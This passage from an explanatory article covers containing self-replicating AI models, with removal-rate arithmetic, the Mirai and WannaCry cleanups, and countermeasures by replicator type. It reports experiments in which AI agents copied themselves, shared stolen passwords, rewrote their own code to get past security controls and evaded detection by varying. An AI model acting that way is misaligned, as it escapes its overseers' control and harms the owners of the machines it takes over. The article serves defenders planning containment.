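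Once someone has downloaded a model, the provider can't delete the files or disable them remotely. It can still take down its own page, ask hubs to remove copies and tell business customers to stop using the model. The Act's definition of a deployer also leaves out people who use AI for personal, nonprofessional purposes, so a recall might not legally cover a hobbyist's copy.

The Act's definitions do not clearly cover stolen models. A provider is someone who develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, which doesn't obviously describe a thief. A model stolen during development may not count as a general-purpose model yet, because the definition excludes models used for research before they reach the market. The Act also does little to regulate people who make derivatives. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, someone who alters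 a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the alteration takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and a typical fine-tune uses far less. The Commission does not appear to have ordered a recall yet, so it is uncertain how it would interpret these definitions.

### Removing copies faster than they appear

For copies that spread themselves, the question is whether each one lasts long enough to replace itself. If defenders remove copies at a steady rate, the number changes like this:

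change per hour = copies × (0.69 ÷ doubling time − 1 ÷ average life)

The doubling time here is the one the system would have if nobody removed anything, in hours. The number of copies falls when:

average life < doubling time ÷ 0.69

| System | Doubling time without removals | Average life must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 53 minutes |
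| Qwen3.6-27B copying itself, with 33% success | 130 minutes | 3.1 hours |
| The worm of Guan and colleagues, averaged over a week | 38 hours | 2.3 days |
| A model on household devices, if it doubles every three days | 3 days | 4.3 days |

Nobody could have cleaned up Slammer by hand within 12 seconds, but removing copies within four days is a realistic target if someone is already looking for them. However, the four days include any time before a copy is noticed, and the intruders in Mandiant's investigations went undetected for a median of 14 days.

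If copies of the system that doubles every 130 minutes last two hours on average, their number halves about every four hours, and 1,000 copies shrink to one in about 38 hours. If they last six hours, their number still grows but doubles only every four and a half hours, so removal that is too slow to stop an outbreak can still give defenders more time.

Starting early matters because the number of copies defenders must remove each hour grows with the number already out. Keeping the total level at 10 copies means removing about three an hour, while keeping it level at 1,000 means removing 320 an hour.

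Defenders can also reduce the number of new copies. With an average life of six hours, each copy in this example makes about 1.9 others. Patching just under half of the vulnerable machines would bring that down to one, if a copy spends as much time attacking a patched machine as a vulnerable one. Cleaning a machine without fixing the weakness leaves it open to the next copy. In the system that Guan and colleagues built, the surviving copies could retake cleaned machines.

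### How quickly people cleaned up Mirai

Mirai is malware that has infected cameras, video recorders and routers since 2016, mostly by trying factory-set passwords. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied its removal with a European internet provider that has several million customers. More than 87% of the infected addresses they observed worldwide were on home broadband networks, so internet providers were well placed to identify the owners.

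The provider already put some infected customers into quarantine, where they could reach only 41 approved websites and saw a page explaining how to clean their devices. For the experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 123 customers to quarantine, an email or no notice for 14 days.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 5 days | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 88% | 92% | 26 hours |
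| Email only | 40 | 55% | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 60% | 74% | 66 hours |

Email made no measurable difference. Quarantine's advantage over no notice was statistically significant, though the groups were small. A related study, *Understanding the role of IoT end users in Miria-Like bot remediation*, found that quarantined customers had infections 29% to 85% shorter than others.

Most of the devices in the group that received no notice became clean anyway, partly because Mirai exists only in a device's memory and disappears when the device restarts. An AI replicator would have to keep its weights on disk, where they survive a restart, and it could set itself to start again, so fewer machines would become clean without intervention.

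The removal condition depends on the average life, which a few long infections can raise far above the median. In the group without notice, 26% of devices were still infected after 14 days, which adds at least 3.6 days to the average. Another 14% became clean between days 5 and 14, adding at least 0.7 days. Together, these devices bring the average to about 4.3 days, the limit for a system that doubles every three days, and the remaining 60% raise it further. The same calculation for the quarantine group gives a minimum of 1.3 days, so its full average could well have been below the limit. A quarantined device also can't infect others on the internet before its owner cleans it.

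But the times in the study start when the provider learned of an infection. The reports it relied on covered only about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers saw on its network each day, so a provider can quarantine every customer reported to it and still leave most infected machines connected.

Reinfection was surprisingly rare. Only 5 of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the experiment had another infection in the following five months, even though vulnerable devices in the laboratory caught Mirai again within minutes. Çetin and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation, so the same result shouldn't be expected with other kinds of malware.

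La Nouvelle Tribune reports that Anthropic's researchers see the 92% figure as something defenders could build on. They also recommend preparing for a world in which self-replicating models never entirely go away. Cost is one obstacle to wider use of quarantine. Noroozian's *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* describes it as effective but costly, and Çetin and colleagues say internet providers have little incentive to pay for it. Even the provider in their study did not quarantine business customers or customers of its cheaper brand, and it only sent an email when the quarantine system was full.

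### How one web address stopped WannaCry

WannaCry began spreading on 12 May 2017, encrypting files on Windows computers and demanding payment. Guan and colleagues note that it reached hundreds of thousands of systems within days, although a patch for the weakness it exploited had been available for months.

Each copy of the WannaCry worm first tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered, and it shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, found the address in the code and registered it the same afternoon for about $10, without knowing what would happen. New copies then got an answer and shut down, which ended most of the spread within a day of its start.

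The registration did not recover encrypted files, repair the weakness or protect computers that couldn't reach the address. Within days, altered versions appeared with a different address, which another researcher registered, or with no check at all. Patching took longer but gave patched machines lasting protection. In August 2018 a variant of WannaCry halted production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC after infecting unpatched machines.

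WannaCry contained a kill switch that defenders could use to stop it from spreading. *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned there would be no central way to switch off replicating models, and advised securing devices in advance.

### Where each kind of replicator is vulnerable

Which measures work best depends on where the model runs.

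| Measure | Own weights | Shared model | Commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Leaves fewer GPU machines to capture | Leaves fewer machines of any kind to capture | Does the same, but has no effect on servers the agent rents |
| Dividing the network | Can block the transfer of weights | Can also separate copies from their GPU machine | Can block access to the provider |
| Canceling credentials | Closes stolen logins | Closes logins that copies share with one another | Also stops copies that use a stolen API key |
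| Controlling GPUs | Stops each copy directly | Slows or stops many copies at once | Has little effect |
| Cutting off the commercial model | Has no effect | Has no effect | Stops the agent until it finds another model or account |

Even when an AI agent can get around a patch by finding another weakness, the search takes time, which lengthens the doubling time.

Dividing a network into parts with few connections between them limits how far any attack can spread, whatever weakness it uses. The barriers should be outside the machines they protect. Guan and colleagues several times saw agents rewrite their own code to get around security controls on the machine the agents were using. The researchers therefore kept every barrier around the experiment out of the agents' reach, in the software that ran the virtual machines, and blocked all outgoing traffic by default.

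The copies in that experiment also shared any passwords they found, so a password stolen from one machine could help all of them. The account's owner could shut them all out again by changing that password, but only if the owner knew the copies had it. In practice, the owner may not know which passwords the copies have and may need to replace every password on the network.

For a system whose agents share a model, cleaning the GPU servers first has the largest effect. If defenders clean nine of ten fully used servers, the system may spread only a tenth as fast, because the last server has to handle all the requests. A doubling time of 130 minutes would become almost 22 hours, and defenders could stop the growth by keeping the average life of a copy below 31 hours instead of 3.1. They would then have to remove the remaining copies before the agents capture more GPUs, because any remaining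 copy can use a new one.

A model spread over household devices is fragile in a different way, because losing one device stops it. If each TV box stays infected for five days on average and is equally likely to drop out at any time, a group of 15 loses one about every eight hours. The system would need spare boxes and a way to add them, and experiments so far do not show whether a small model could manage that on its own.

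An agent that depends on a commercial model is the easiest to stop once the provider recognizes it, because closing the account stops every copy that uses that account. But the provider may have trouble telling the agent from an ordinary customer, and an agent with several stolen keys can switch to another key. The agent's text files also remain on the captured machines, so it can resume with another company's model or an open-weight one.

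### Why identical copies are easier to stop

If every copy is the same, a defender who learns to recognize one can recognize them all. Researchers could count Mirai infections because of a shortcut in how it scans for new victims. Each scanning packet carries a 32-bit number that is normally random, but Mirai sets it to the target's address. An unrelated packet would match by chance only about once in 4.3 billion. Having identical copies also made WannaCry easy to stop, because every copy checked the same web address.

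A search for a shared feature misses any variant that lacks it. Çetin and colleagues could not entirely rule out that some apparently clean devices had caught a new version of Mirai without the shortcut. Suppose a search removes 90% of all copies overnight but misses a variant that makes up the rest. The variant needs 3.3 doublings to restore the old total, which takes about seven hours if it doubles every 130 minutes and ten days if it doubles every three days. Repeating the search then finds nothing, because every copy is now the variant.

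AI replicators are likely to vary in how they break in and what programs they leave behind, even when their weights are identical, so the weight file would be the most stable thing to search for. If the model is closed, a matching hash on an outside machine would be strong evidence of a stolen copy, because only the developer and the companies that host the model should have the file. If it is a popular open-weight model, many people will have downloaded the same file themselves, so investigators would still have to find out how it got onto each machine.
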